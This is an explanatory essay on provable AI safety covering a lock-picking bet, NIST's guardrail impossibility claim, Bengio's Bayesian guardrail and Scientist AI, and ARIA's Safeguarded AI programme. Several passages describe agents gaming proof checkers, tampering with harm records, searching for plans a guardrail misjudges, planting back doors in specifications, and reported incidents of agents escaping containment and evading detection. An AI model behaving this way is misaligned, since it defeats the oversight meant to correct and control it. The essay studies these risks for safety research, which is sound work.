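Hatfield-Dodds also called the whole programme vaporware, a word for products that companies announce but never deliver. Goldhaber thought this unfair so soon after the joint paper. By then the two men had money on a related question. In the discussion of the fourteen projects, Hatfield-Dodds had picked out the unpickable lock as a compact test of the approach and offered to bet that nobody would make one. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against $10,000. They agreed these terms:

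- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a mechanical lock design with a formal proof that mechanical picking cannot open it, or if fewer than three consistent copies exist.
- If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one, for instance in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail.
- The design must be public before the attempts and allow at least a thousand different keys.
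- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each gives half his stake to charity.

At these odds Goldhaber would break even with a one in eleven chance of winning, about 9 per cent. He later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10 per cent because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had, but he did not concede. As of 5 December 2026, the first deadline was less than four weeks away and neither man had posted a result in the discussion.

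Even a machine as small as a lock raises the problem of specification, because somebody has to define picking. Commenters asked whether picking would include using an electronic key that changes shape and senses pressure. Omohundro wanted to rule out such devices by separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that the accessible part reveals nothing about the right key. In May 2026 Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) covered the defeat of another supposedly unpickable lock, but that lock had no proof and does not affect the bet. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried to produce a provably unpickable lock, the result will be better evidence of how little work advocates have put into physical demonstrations than of whether such a lock is possible.

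### NIST's Gödel-style proof

In June 2026 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced a proof that "no finite set of guardrails" can protect an AI against every adversarial prompt. It is the work of the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev and resembles Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of the theorem by Gregory Chaitin:

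1. Take all the prompts that a policy blocks. There are infinitely many, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless text.
2. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a blocked prompt. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many x.
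3. Write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a proof of the statement for some x, and then outputs that x.
4. This program is short. Only the number n changes, and writing it down takes about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits if n is a million. For large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a short program would output an x that supposedly has no short program. A checker that accepts only true statements can therefore never accept such a proof.

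The argument shows that some true statements about the *complexity* of blocked prompts have no proof that the checker can accept. Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, but this does not follow. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and step 3 even assumes that a program can list the blocked prompts. For example, a machine that accepts only the commands "open" and "close" blocks infinitely many prompts, and the theorem applies to them, but no other command will get through. Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length has the same gap.

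NIST concludes from the proof that developers should keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The ambiguity of language makes these steps necessary even without the proof. A request to explain how people break banks' encryption, for example, could come from a historian, a researcher or a thief. None of this affects a proof about a pump controller or a file reader with a precise specification, and Ammann had already given up on proving chatbots safe.

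*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) presents another impossibility result, which applies more directly to gatekeepers. In that paper, a guardrail is *sound* if it blocks every dangerous program and *complete* if it blocks only dangerous programs. No algorithm can be both if a program's behavior determines whether it is dangerous. A gatekeeper can still be sound by rejecting every program it cannot prove safe, as Dalrymple and Ammann proposed, but it will then reject some safe programs too. The theorem does not give the number of safe programs rejected, which determines whether the gatekeeper is practical.

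Self-modifying AI is harder to verify. According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), people can verify a fixed system, but no general algorithm can certify in advance that a system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. A gatekeeper would have to check each new version and reject any it could not prove safe.

### What still applies to software

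Most of Dickson's objections are much weaker if the goal is a correct program. A program already follows formal rules, nobody has to simulate a body, and a proof can cover every input without measuring any of them. Dickson himself recommended more verification of the code that may soon run power plants and water treatment works.

The gap between model and world narrows but does not close. In many memory chips, an attacker can flip bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, a technique called Rowhammer. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents does not cover this attack. Omohundro, who raised the example, thought a full solution would probably need a model of the chip's electromagnetic and material physics.

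The specification problem also remains. Wei Dai warned in the discussion of the fourteen projects that, even after decades of practice, cryptographers often prove a scheme secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in the definition of security. It is fairly easy to specify that a program never writes outside its own memory, but much harder to specify a secure voting system, because somebody has to anticipate every way of cheating.

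Dickson's fifth objection was that the owner of a machine cannot tell whether it is the one the proof describes. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and users of an online service cannot inspect the machine at all. He thought such guarantees would need continuous physical inspection. Ammann proposed cryptographic certificates that tie a proof to a particular system, backed by tamper-resistant hardware. This works well for a program people run themselves, since they can check that it is exactly the verified one, but they still have to trust the hardware when the program runs in someone else's data centre.

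AI agents may also attack the proof checker. *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug*, a post by formal-methods researchers, predicts that agents rewarded in training for proofs that pass a checker will learn to exploit its flaws.

Hatfield-Dodds liked the idea of using AI to write verified software but objected to presenting it as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. A commenter on Ammann's reply agreed that better software security is not really an AI safety programme. Others answered that security and AI safety are connected, because a company that has made its model safe gains little if a foreign government steals a copy and uses it for something else. Verified software could make that theft harder, but it would not make the model safer for the people meant to have it.

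## 2024 to 2026: Bengio's guardrail for models that nobody has verified

By early 2025 Ammann had given up on proving chatbots safe. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer at the Université de Montréal and a co-author of the joint paper, was working on a weaker guarantee that might still cover them. His approach leaves the AI agent unverified and adds a separate component, called a *guardrail*, to block any action that seems too likely to cause harm.

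In August 2024, Bengio described safety tests as spot checks in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. He thought the law should require them, but he shared the doubts raised in the joint paper about models that pass. A guardrail has an easier task than a tester because it evaluates one action at a time, in a context that is already known.

### From theories to a refusal

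Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out the mathematics. Their guardrail works as follows:

1. It starts with a list of theories about the world. Each theory gives a probability for everything the system might observe, and a probability that a given action causes harm.
2. Each theory has a prior probability, which is its weight before any data arrive.
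3. The data change these weights. A theory's posterior probability is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability that it gave to the observed data, so theories that predicted the data well gain weight.
4. When the agent proposes an action, the guardrail picks out the theories that are still plausible and takes the highest probability of harm that any of them gives.
5. If that figure is above the threshold, the guardrail refuses the action.

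A simpler guardrail would average the theories' harm probabilities, weighting each by the theory's posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues explain the problem with averaging by comparing the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A vote works if the majority agrees with that person about the danger. But if that person is in the minority, only the most pessimistic forecast is certain to be at least as high as the correct one.

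### The bounds for independent and dependent data

The paper proves upper bounds on the true probability of harm, which is the probability under the correct theory. The bounds hold only if the correct theory is on the list and has a prior probability above zero. The list may be infinite, but it must be possible to number its entries.

The first bound is for *independent* data, where every observation comes from the same unchanging source and none affects the next. It also requires that no two theories make identical predictions. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by its harm probability and picks the theory with the largest product. After enough observations, that theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true one. This is because the correct theory eventually has a higher posterior than any other, so another theory can have a larger product only if its harm probability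 is higher. But the theorem does not give the number of observations needed, so a developer cannot tell when the bound starts to hold.

An agent's data are usually *dependent*, because its actions affect what it observes next. The correct theory may then never become more probable than the others, but its posterior probability is unlikely to fall far below its prior. For any δ between 0 and 1, the chance that the posterior ever drops below δ times the prior is at most δ. For example, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that it ever falls below a twentieth of the prior.

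The second bound uses this fact to define "plausible". Rank the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest, and choose a number α between 0 and 1. The nth theory is plausible if

posterior of theory n ≥ α × (sum of the posteriors of theories 1 to n)

If α is less than δ times the correct theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the correct theory is always in the plausible set. When it is, the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set assigns to an action is at least the true probability, for every action and at every moment. This bound does not require independent observations or distinct theories. However, the developer does not know which theory is correct, and so has to choose α without knowing that theory's prior.

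### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that an agent proposes an action, the threshold for refusal is 0.02, and three theories remain. All the numbers are invented.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product | Plausible if α is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 1 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.02 |

The products add up to an average harm probability of 0.0169. This is below the threshold of 0.02, so a guardrail that averages allows the action. The rule for independent data picks theory C, which has the largest product, and blocks the action because the harm probability under C is 0.6.

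Under the rule for dependent data, if α is 0.02 or less, all three theories are plausible and the highest harm probability is 0.6. If α is between 0.02 and about 0.08, only A and B are plausible and the highest harm probability is 0.05. The guardrail blocks the action in both cases. If α is larger, only A is plausible, and the guardrail allows the action.

The guarantee limits the choice of α. If the correct theory had a prior of 0.1 and the developer wants 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), α must be below 0.005, so all three theories count. The paper also gives a weaker bound for dependent data, which divides the largest product by δ times the correct theory's prior. Here that is 0.012 ÷ 0.005, or 2.4, which is useless as a bound because no probability can exceed 1.

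The guardrail's caution can lead it to block low-risk actions. If theory A is correct, this action had only a one in a thousand chance of causing harm, and the guardrail blocked it because of a theory with a posterior probability of 2 per cent.

### Slot machines that explode

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Each of the ten arms had a random list of ten features that were either on or off. A hidden list of the same kind determined which features were rewarded. An arm's average reward was the number of rewarded features it had, with random noise added each time the agent chose it. The agent was given each arm's features but had to infer the hidden list from the rewards it received. It started by assigning equal probability to all 1,024 possible lists.

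If a reward exceeded a limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The researchers set the limit at the average reward one would expect from the best arm, so the most profitable choices were also the most dangerous. They meant this to resemble a business whose profits conflict with safety. An episode lasted at most 25 turns, and they ran 10,000 episodes for each of several thresholds.

They compared the two cautious rules with averaging and with a "cheating" guardrail that knew the hidden list:

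- **Cheating:** there were almost no explosions at low thresholds, but many at a threshold of 0.1. An agent that takes a 10 per cent risk 25 times has a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion.
- **Averaging:** there were no explosions at low thresholds. At higher ones there were many, and the agent generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.
- **Rule for dependent data:** with α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it blocked very little and explosions were common. In between, it did about as well as averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse.
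- **Rule for independent data:** it was about as restrictive as the other rule with a low α, although the data were not independent.

The results fit the theory but are not a strong case for using the cautious rule. With 1,024 equally likely lists, the correct one has a prior of about 0.001, so the theorem guarantees nothing if α is higher than that. For 95 per cent confidence, α must be below about 0.00005, and with α close to 0 the agent could hardly act. In a separate test without a guardrail, when α was large, the rule usually underestimated the danger of actions with a true harm probability of 0.5. The bandit was also small enough for a computer to calculate every posterior exactly, which is impossible for a guardrail judging actions in the real world.

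### A predictor beside an untrusted agent

In February 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that could supply the probabilities, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part generates theories that explain the data, and the other uses them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The system is meant to be *non-agentic*, meaning that it does not pursue goals. It keeps no memory between questions, and its only output is a probability.

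Scientist AI also has to separate what people say from what is true. A language model learns to continue human text, which includes mistakes and lies. Scientist AI would instead treat "someone wrote X" as an observation and "X is true" as one possible explanation for it.

As a guardrail, Scientist AI would check each action that an untrusted agent proposes. It would list the plausible readings of a safety rule and estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of them. If that probability exceeded a threshold, it would block the action, and a simpler AI with narrower powers might take over. Developers could also use Scientist AI while training the agent, to look for dangerous behaviour before release.

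The predictor has to be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent may find harmful actions that the predictor rates as safe. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone with such a predictor would use the untrusted agent. One answer is that companies already sell agents, and Bengio and colleagues designed the guardrail for a world in which companies do so "in spite of the risks".

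The guardrail must also be able to stop the agent. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes tests of a different system, which gave agents forecasts only as advice. One agent, handling an appeal over a removed video, received a risk score of zero, concluded that it had met all the procedural conditions, and went ahead with its original action. Bengio's guardrail would block an action with a high risk score whatever the agent decided, but a wrong score of zero would do just as much damage.

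Like the joint paper's "anytime" portfolio, the plan paired a quick method with a more ambitious one. In the short term, the researchers would fine-tune an existing language model to explain possible harms and estimate their probability. In the long term, they would train Scientist AI from scratch, so that it would not start out imitating people.

### What LawZero has produced

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported that the governments of Canada and Germany have since provided CAN$300 million. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components at scale.

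LawZero's published research includes a non-technical overview of the design and an experiment on existing language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, by blanking out part of that activity or adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters identified the sentence easily and could learn to tell the two disturbances apart. Developers have used blanking in training and sometimes add noise when a model is in use, so a model might be able to detect whether it is in training. The result supports Bengio's doubts about tests, but it is not evidence that Scientist AI works.

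LawZero's main argument for the predictor's safety appeared in July 2026 in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper sets two requirements for training. First, developers must label the data so that the predictor can distinguish a measurement or a proof from a claim somebody made. Second, training must never reward the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers, because it could then learn to choose answers for their effects rather than their accuracy.

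The central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, defined as one that would make a serious harm too likely even with the guardrail in place:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

All possible predictors are weighted by how likely they are before training and grouped by how badly they fit the training target. R is the largest weighted share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand (invented numbers), the chance would be at most one in a million.

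Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a predictor that enabled a large, complicated harm would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because training does not reward such coordination. Both arguments are plausible, but neither rests on measurements of a trained network. The paper also leaves much to later work. For example, it states requirements for labelling the data but gives no finished method.

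The theorem does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, misuse, or questions designed to fool the predictor. The last exclusion matters most for a guardrail, because an untrusted agent chooses the actions the predictor judges. The agent could try many harmful plans until one received a low harm score. The theorem therefore gives much more reason to trust the predictor on its own than to trust it as a guardrail against a hostile agent.

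The 2026 guardrail is also less cautious than the 2024 version. It compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it releases nothing, averaging both over theories. In the invented example, theory C would again count for only 2 per cent. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests estimating a range of harm probabilities and using the upper end, so that the guardrail could approve an action, refuse it or defer the decision. This would restore the caution, but probably also some of the excessive refusals.

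### If the correct theory is missing

Both bounds from 2024 fail if the correct theory is not on the list. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online critique, calls the argument circular for an AI with open-ended uses. Hatfield-Dodds had made a similar objection to the joint paper, that somebody still has to check that the world model is adequate.

Bengio and colleagues had noted that, with independent data, the posterior then settles on the theories closest to the truth. But a theory can predict everyday events better than any other and still be wrong about a rare disaster. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues replied that their list contains everything one can write in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code, including every known scientific model.

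Such a long list can also make the guardrail too cautious. In Bengio and colleagues' 2025 design, a theory's prior halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. A correct theory that takes 100 bits would have a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and α would have to be smaller still. Almost any theory that the data had not ruled out would then count as plausible, and at least one of them would probably predict disaster. The 2024 paper lists excessive caution as an open problem and suggests looking for bounds that need only partial theories, like the stories people tell themselves before a risky decision about what might go wrong.

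### If a neural network only approximates the posterior

No computer can calculate the posterior of every theory one can write down, so a neural network would have to estimate it. The bounds apply to exact posteriors and give no protection if the estimate is wrong. Suppose α is 0.01 and the network gives theory C a posterior of 0.002 instead of 0.02. Theory C no longer counts as plausible, and the highest harm probability falls from 0.6 to 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, the guardrail would now approve the action.

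Some errors would be accidental, because one can never be sure of having found every good theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Errors might also favour the agent, and one question in the abstract of Bengio's GS AI seminar talk, *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, is whether training could itself create loopholes that make the estimates too optimistic about harm.

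Bengio's main reply is that more computing power brings the estimates closer to the exact posterior, so a more powerful predictor should be safer, whereas more powerful agents tend to be more dangerous. In the meantime, the 2025 paper recommends giving the predictor all existing scientific theories, letting it reason longer about difficult cases, and using a stricter threshold when its estimates are uncertain. Bengio and colleagues add that an approximation error does not by itself give the predictor a reason to steer events.

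The last reply reasonably answers the fear of a scheming predictor, but a guardrail that approves a dangerous action by mistake has still failed. The first reply applies only in the limit of unlimited computing power, so a developer can't use it to work out how large the error is today. A stricter threshold helps only if the developer can estimate that error. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with other, partly independent checks, which would at least catch some of its mistakes.

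A network may also contain information that its answers do not reflect, a problem known as *eliciting latent knowledge*. In LawZero's design, the predictor lists the statements that support a forecast and gives each one a probability, so that people can inspect the reasoning. Bengio and colleagues admit that this only partly solves the problem, because some of what a network has learned may be impossible to put into words.

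### If nobody can define harm

In the mathematics, harm is an event that either happens or does not. Unlike a formal proof, the guardrail does not need a finished definition of harm, because it can assign probabilities to several readings of a rule and refuse an action that is dangerous under any plausible one. This helps when a rule is ambiguous, but not if every reading misses the harm. Bengio and colleagues also left open how to turn rules in ordinary language into events with probabilities.

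They also considered an agent that tampers with the record. Under one theory, a variable is 1 when harm occurs. Under another, it is 1 when somebody records harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. If the agent corrupts the records, the data start to favour the second theory, which is wrong. With a small enough α, both theories stay plausible until the first failure. If the first theory also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

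### If a developer leaves the guardrail out

The bounds don't apply to an agent that runs without a guardrail. As with gatekeepers, developers have a commercial reason to leave the guardrail out, or to set α so high that it rarely intervenes. Someone could also turn the predictor into an agent, as Hatfield-Dodds had described for AI tools. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* concludes that people have to enforce a commitment to keep the predictor free of goals, because no theorem about training can stop someone from building an agent around it.

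Bengio and colleagues write that a second copy of Scientist AI could refuse dangerous questions, but that technical solutions alone cannot deal with these risks. They also call for laws, legal incentives and international treaties. Because even those might fail, they suggest that people may eventually need a safe superintelligent agent to defend themselves against an unsafe one. Scientist AI would first help researchers find out whether a safe one is possible.

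A single company can adopt the guardrail without waiting for its rivals, which makes it easier to introduce than Dalrymple's agreement on gatekeepers. But the guardrail protects people only from that company's agents, so it is a partial answer if AI development does not slow down.

### Bengio's expectations from 2024 to late 2026

Bengio became more confident about the technical approach. In 2024, he and his co-authors called designing AI with quantitative safety guarantees an open problem, and the only good news in his blog post was that the estimates would improve with more computing power. In 2025, they had a research plan and hoped others would invest in it. By July 2026, Bengio and colleagues were calling their theorem "an optimistic safety result" and arguing that the same training could make a predictor both accurate and safe.

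Bengio still supported limits on AI development. In 2024 he wanted the law to require safety tests. The 2025 paper argued that people should not build superintelligent agents before finding out how to make them safe, and that only global coordination could end the race between companies and countries. It also suggested that a safe way to get most of AI's benefits would make such coordination easier. Dalrymple had similarly hoped that a successful demonstration would lead to an agreement. In October 2025 Bengio signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe.

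Bengio's warnings became more urgent in the autumn of 2026. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published on 11 September, he discussed recent incidents in which agents had escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and launched cyberattacks nobody had asked for. A few days later, according to The Korea Times, he said that humanity was "losing control" of AI and called for treaties and for guardrails like those on nuclear arms.

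On 8 October the newsletter Transformer published a letter in which Bengio (2026) urged employees who put safety first to leave the companies building frontier models. He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, and admitted that he had long played down the risks because he wanted to continue work he loved. In late 2026 he told CBS News that "we're racing towards huge dangers".

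## November 2025 to May 2026: the British programme changes its plan

Bengio was also scientific director of Safeguarded AI, the British programme that Dalrymple founded. Until late 2025, the programme aimed to show that powerful AI could work behind gatekeepers. By May 2026, ARIA had cancelled one of the programme's three strands, dropped half of another, changed its director and published a new thesis. The programme kept its £59 million budget and was still due to finish at the end of 2027, but it no longer relied on an international agreement.

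The *tools* strand builds languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs. The *machine-learning* strand would have adapted frontier models to use them. The *applications* strand tests the results in fields such as energy and medicine.

### One £18 million grant

In April 2025, ARIA offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams, which would spend three and a half months planning the machine-learning strand. In June, ARIA invited full proposals for a single grant of £18 million, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget. The work would run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, and the winner would have four things to build:

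- **World models:** AI that helps experts turn what they know into mathematical models, which people can audit and use to predict the effects of an action.
- **Coherent reasoning:** efficient ways to draw correct conclusions from a world model when an exact calculation would take too long.
- **Safety verification:** a check that a proposed action or plan meets the specification. This could be a formal proof, or an estimated probability of harm that becomes reliable as computing power grows. The second option is close to Bengio's guardrail.
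- **Trained controllers:** AI that performs a task well with safety guarantees for a limited time ahead, plus a more cautious backup that takes over if the check fails.

The most capable AI would do its work inside a sealed facility. Only narrower systems with guarantees would leave it.

ARIA set strict conditions because the same methods could make AI meet a harmful specification. The host had to be a British non-profit with excellent security, a board devoted to the public interest and at least £3.6 million from other funders. Companies and universities could host the work only by setting up a separate non-profit. Applicants could write up to 10 pages on the technical questions and up to 40 on the organisational ones. In its April call, ARIA had warned that it might not fund anyone.

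Both calls also asked applicants to forecast their results over the two years, accounting for general AI progress and "assuming no slowdown". ARIA was therefore already planning for AI development to continue, though it still hoped the programme would lead to international cooperation on how to deploy AI.

### Capabilities "by default"

Applications were due on 1 October 2025. Close to that date, Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably not select any applicants. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, as did ARIA's chief executive. ARIA published Dalrymple's account of the decision on 28 November.

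Dalrymple now expected many of the capabilities he had wanted to fund to "come online soon by default" as AI companies improved their general models. He therefore saw much less value in a dedicated team than he had before.

He based this partly on measurements by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI capabilities. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. ARIA illustrated the interview with a graph based on METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Dalrymple said that the last four or five frontier models had exceeded expectations on METR's tests too, though he did not say what figures he had expected.

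Even at that rate, the time horizon would grow about elevenfold during a two-year grant. A model the team specially trained in the first year could easily be worse than an ordinary one by the end of the second.

Ammann cited further evidence in the May 2026 thesis, including METR's updated measurements and a test called MirrorCode. In that test, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

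This evidence from software strongly supports Dalrymple's prediction for writing code and reasonably supports it for finding proofs, which is similar work. The support is weaker for the other parts of the strand, because AI companies have obvious commercial reasons to build better coding models but much less reason to train power-grid controllers that are easy to verify. Dei Vilkinsons, chief executive of HASH, a company the programme funds, wrote in May 2026 that adapting frontier models no longer seemed necessary for using the tools. He also noted that the new thesis had moved away from using AI to build world models. HASH was still investing in that work because it thought the question mattered.

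ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools strand, more than the £14.2 million it had offered earlier in 2025 for the strand's software infrastructure and user interfaces combined (ARIA, 2025).

The decision also reversed the programme's approach to secrecy. The machine-learning team would have worked under tight security, but the tools are open source, and Dalrymple wanted AI companies to train their models on them. It is harder for a model to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Models trained this way would get better at proofs, which would make the tools more useful.

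Better reasoning also helps people who use the models to cause harm, which is why ARIA had wanted a secure facility. But once ordinary models have similar abilities, keeping the programme's methods secret does very little to prevent that harm.

ARIA now relied on companies to supply the capabilities, though it had excluded them as direct hosts because it did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. The new non-profit would have provided a research team and taken over maintenance of the tools in 2027. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann lists the tools' long-term maintenance as an open question.

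### Why ARIA dropped the second phase of applications

In its first call for the applications strand, ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to ten teams to study what industries needed and draft the first models and specifications. A second phase, worth £8.4 million, would have followed about a year later. ARIA planned to choose two to four fields and have working products or pilot projects in them by the end of 2027.

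In early 2026, ARIA announced that it would cancel the second phase and concentrate on cybersecurity. Existing projects could finish, and a few might get extensions. One of the existing project teams, led by HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. HASH has continued this work with industrial partners.

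The two cancelled calls were worth £26.4 million, about 45 per cent of the programme's budget. ARIA said it cancelled the machine-learning grant because companies would probably build the same capabilities, and dropped the second phase of applications because a successful demonstration would no longer do enough to make AI safer.

The original plan assumed that people could not easily get equally capable AI without the safeguards. ARIA said that AI had advanced faster than it had projected, and that this had falsified the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI "might not be made openly available".

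Falsifying this hypothesis required both fast progress and the release of models with these capabilities, because a company can keep a dangerous model to itself. ARIA did not name the models or say whether "openly available" meant models that anyone can download or chat services that anyone can use. Both undermine the plan, but downloadable models do so more permanently, because a company cannot recall copies the way it can shut down a chat service.

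The failure of this hypothesis also helps explain why the programme moved to cybersecurity, where a successful project would protect people from AI that the programme did not control.

### Dalrymple's warning and the change of director

In January 2026, Dalrymple told The Guardian that people could not assume advanced AI systems were reliable, and that the science needed to make them so would probably not arrive in time, given the economic pressure. The programme he founded was meant to produce that science. He thought the next best option was to control and limit the harm. He had not given up on verified software, and in the November interview he had suggested a formally verified firewall as the programme's next demonstration.

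Dalrymple handed the programme over to Ammann a few months later and became its technical adviser. ARIA has not given an exact date, but Kathleen Fisher interviewed them both about the handover as chief executive, and ARIA says she took up that post in February 2026. On 30 April, ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) described the change as recent.

Nothing in ARIA's account suggests a dispute. Its programme directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, and Dalrymple had served almost three. Ammann had worked on the programme since before its launch and, according to ARIA, had effectively been running it alongside him. The new direction also fit her argument, published in early 2025, that proofs worked best for software and well-understood engineered systems.

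### The May 2026 thesis

Ammann's thesis starts from the problem that AI agents can write software far faster than people can check it. She wants AI to also produce the proofs used to verify the software, so that verification becomes fast and cheap enough to keep up.

| | Original plan | May 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Show that AI behind a gatekeeper can outperform current practice in a safety-critical field | Use AI to model and verify important systems much faster and on a larger scale |
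| **Strands** | Tools, machine learning, applications | Tools, applications |
| **First applications** | Energy, supply chains, clinical trials and similar fields | Cybersecurity, then physical infrastructure and other fields |
| **Funding** | £59 million, including £18 million for machine learning | £59 million, with the £18 million moved to tools |
| **End date** | End of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| **Theory of impact** | Successful demonstrations lead to scientific consensus and then to an agreement on gatekeepers | Verified systems and cheaper tools make society more resilient |

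By the time Ammann published the thesis, ARIA had committed all the money for tools but still had some left for applications. A call for cybersecurity projects opened the same month.

The expanded tools strand has taken on part of the cancelled work, especially the search for proofs about systems that contain neural networks. Ammann's preferred technique is to look for a *certificate*, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. For example, suppose a controller at least halves a power grid's deviation from 50 hertz every second. The square of the deviation, which is the certificate, then falls to at most a quarter of its previous value each second, so the grid must move back towards 50 hertz. A checker only has to confirm that the certificate always shrinks by at least that much.

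A real grid has too many interacting parts for anyone to write the certificate by hand. Ammann proposes training a neural network to find one and giving the result to a small, trusted checker. If the network produces a bad certificate, the checker rejects it, as the checker in Dalrymple's plan would have rejected a bad proof.

Ammann also keeps the gatekeeper as an engineering design. She still wants some physical systems to have a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a proof that covers how the three behave together. But she no longer expects rival companies and states to agree to put all their most powerful AI behind such safeguards.

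She describes three ways the programme could have an effect. Projects could produce verified systems that people use. Other developers could apply the open-source tools after the programme ends, and she expects this to matter most. Finally, working examples could change what researchers, governments and standards bodies think is possible. This last route keeps part of Dalrymple's original hope, because a good demonstration might still make an agreement easier, but the plan no longer depends on an agreement.

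The order of events has also changed. In Dalrymple's 2024 plan, guaranteed systems would strengthen society's defences after developers had agreed to restrict frontier AI. Ammann starts with the defences. A company or public agency can adopt them on its own, but must do so while attackers are already using powerful models.

### Two reasons for the change

Ammann gives two reasons for changing the plan. AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million from machine learning to tools. "Timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow" had also become less likely, so ARIA focused on making society more resilient.

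Only the second reason is a response to AI development not slowing down. If governments had agreed in 2025 to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, general models might still have learned to do most of the machine-learning team's work, and the £18 million grant would still have looked like poor value. But the applications strand would have become more important, because companies would have needed working gatekeepers.

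If AI had instead progressed slowly but hopes of an agreement had faded, ARIA would have had good reason to keep the machine-learning team. It would still have needed another way to have an impact, because its original plan was meant to end in an agreement.

The two reasons are connected, because faster progress leaves less time to negotiate. Ammann cites measurements of AI progress by METR and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, but she cites no negotiations or other evidence for the lower chance of consensus. She refers readers to the November interview for a discussion of the changes, but Dalrymple does not mention international consensus there, and neither does ARIA's notice about the applications strand. In the programme's public documents, ARIA therefore explains why it moved the money much better than why it stopped expecting an agreement.

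### What the new plan needs from alignment

One of the thesis's open questions is whether to assume that frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". Ammann writes that the programme does not need to trust AI agents blindly, but that their usefulness depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She therefore plans to keep watching whether alignment methods still work as models become more capable or developers build them differently. She does not define "reasonably steerable" or say what result would make her change the plan.

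The programme ends well before 2030, but that horizon makes sense because Ammann expects other developers to build the most important applications later, using whatever models are available then.

A sound proof checker rejects false proofs whatever the agent that submitted them intended, which removes one need for alignment. But agents will also help write the specifications, and the checker cannot verify that a specification expresses what people want. Suppose agents build a login service and prove that nobody can enter without valid credentials. If one of them has defined "valid" to include a secret maintenance password, the proof is correct but the service has a back door.

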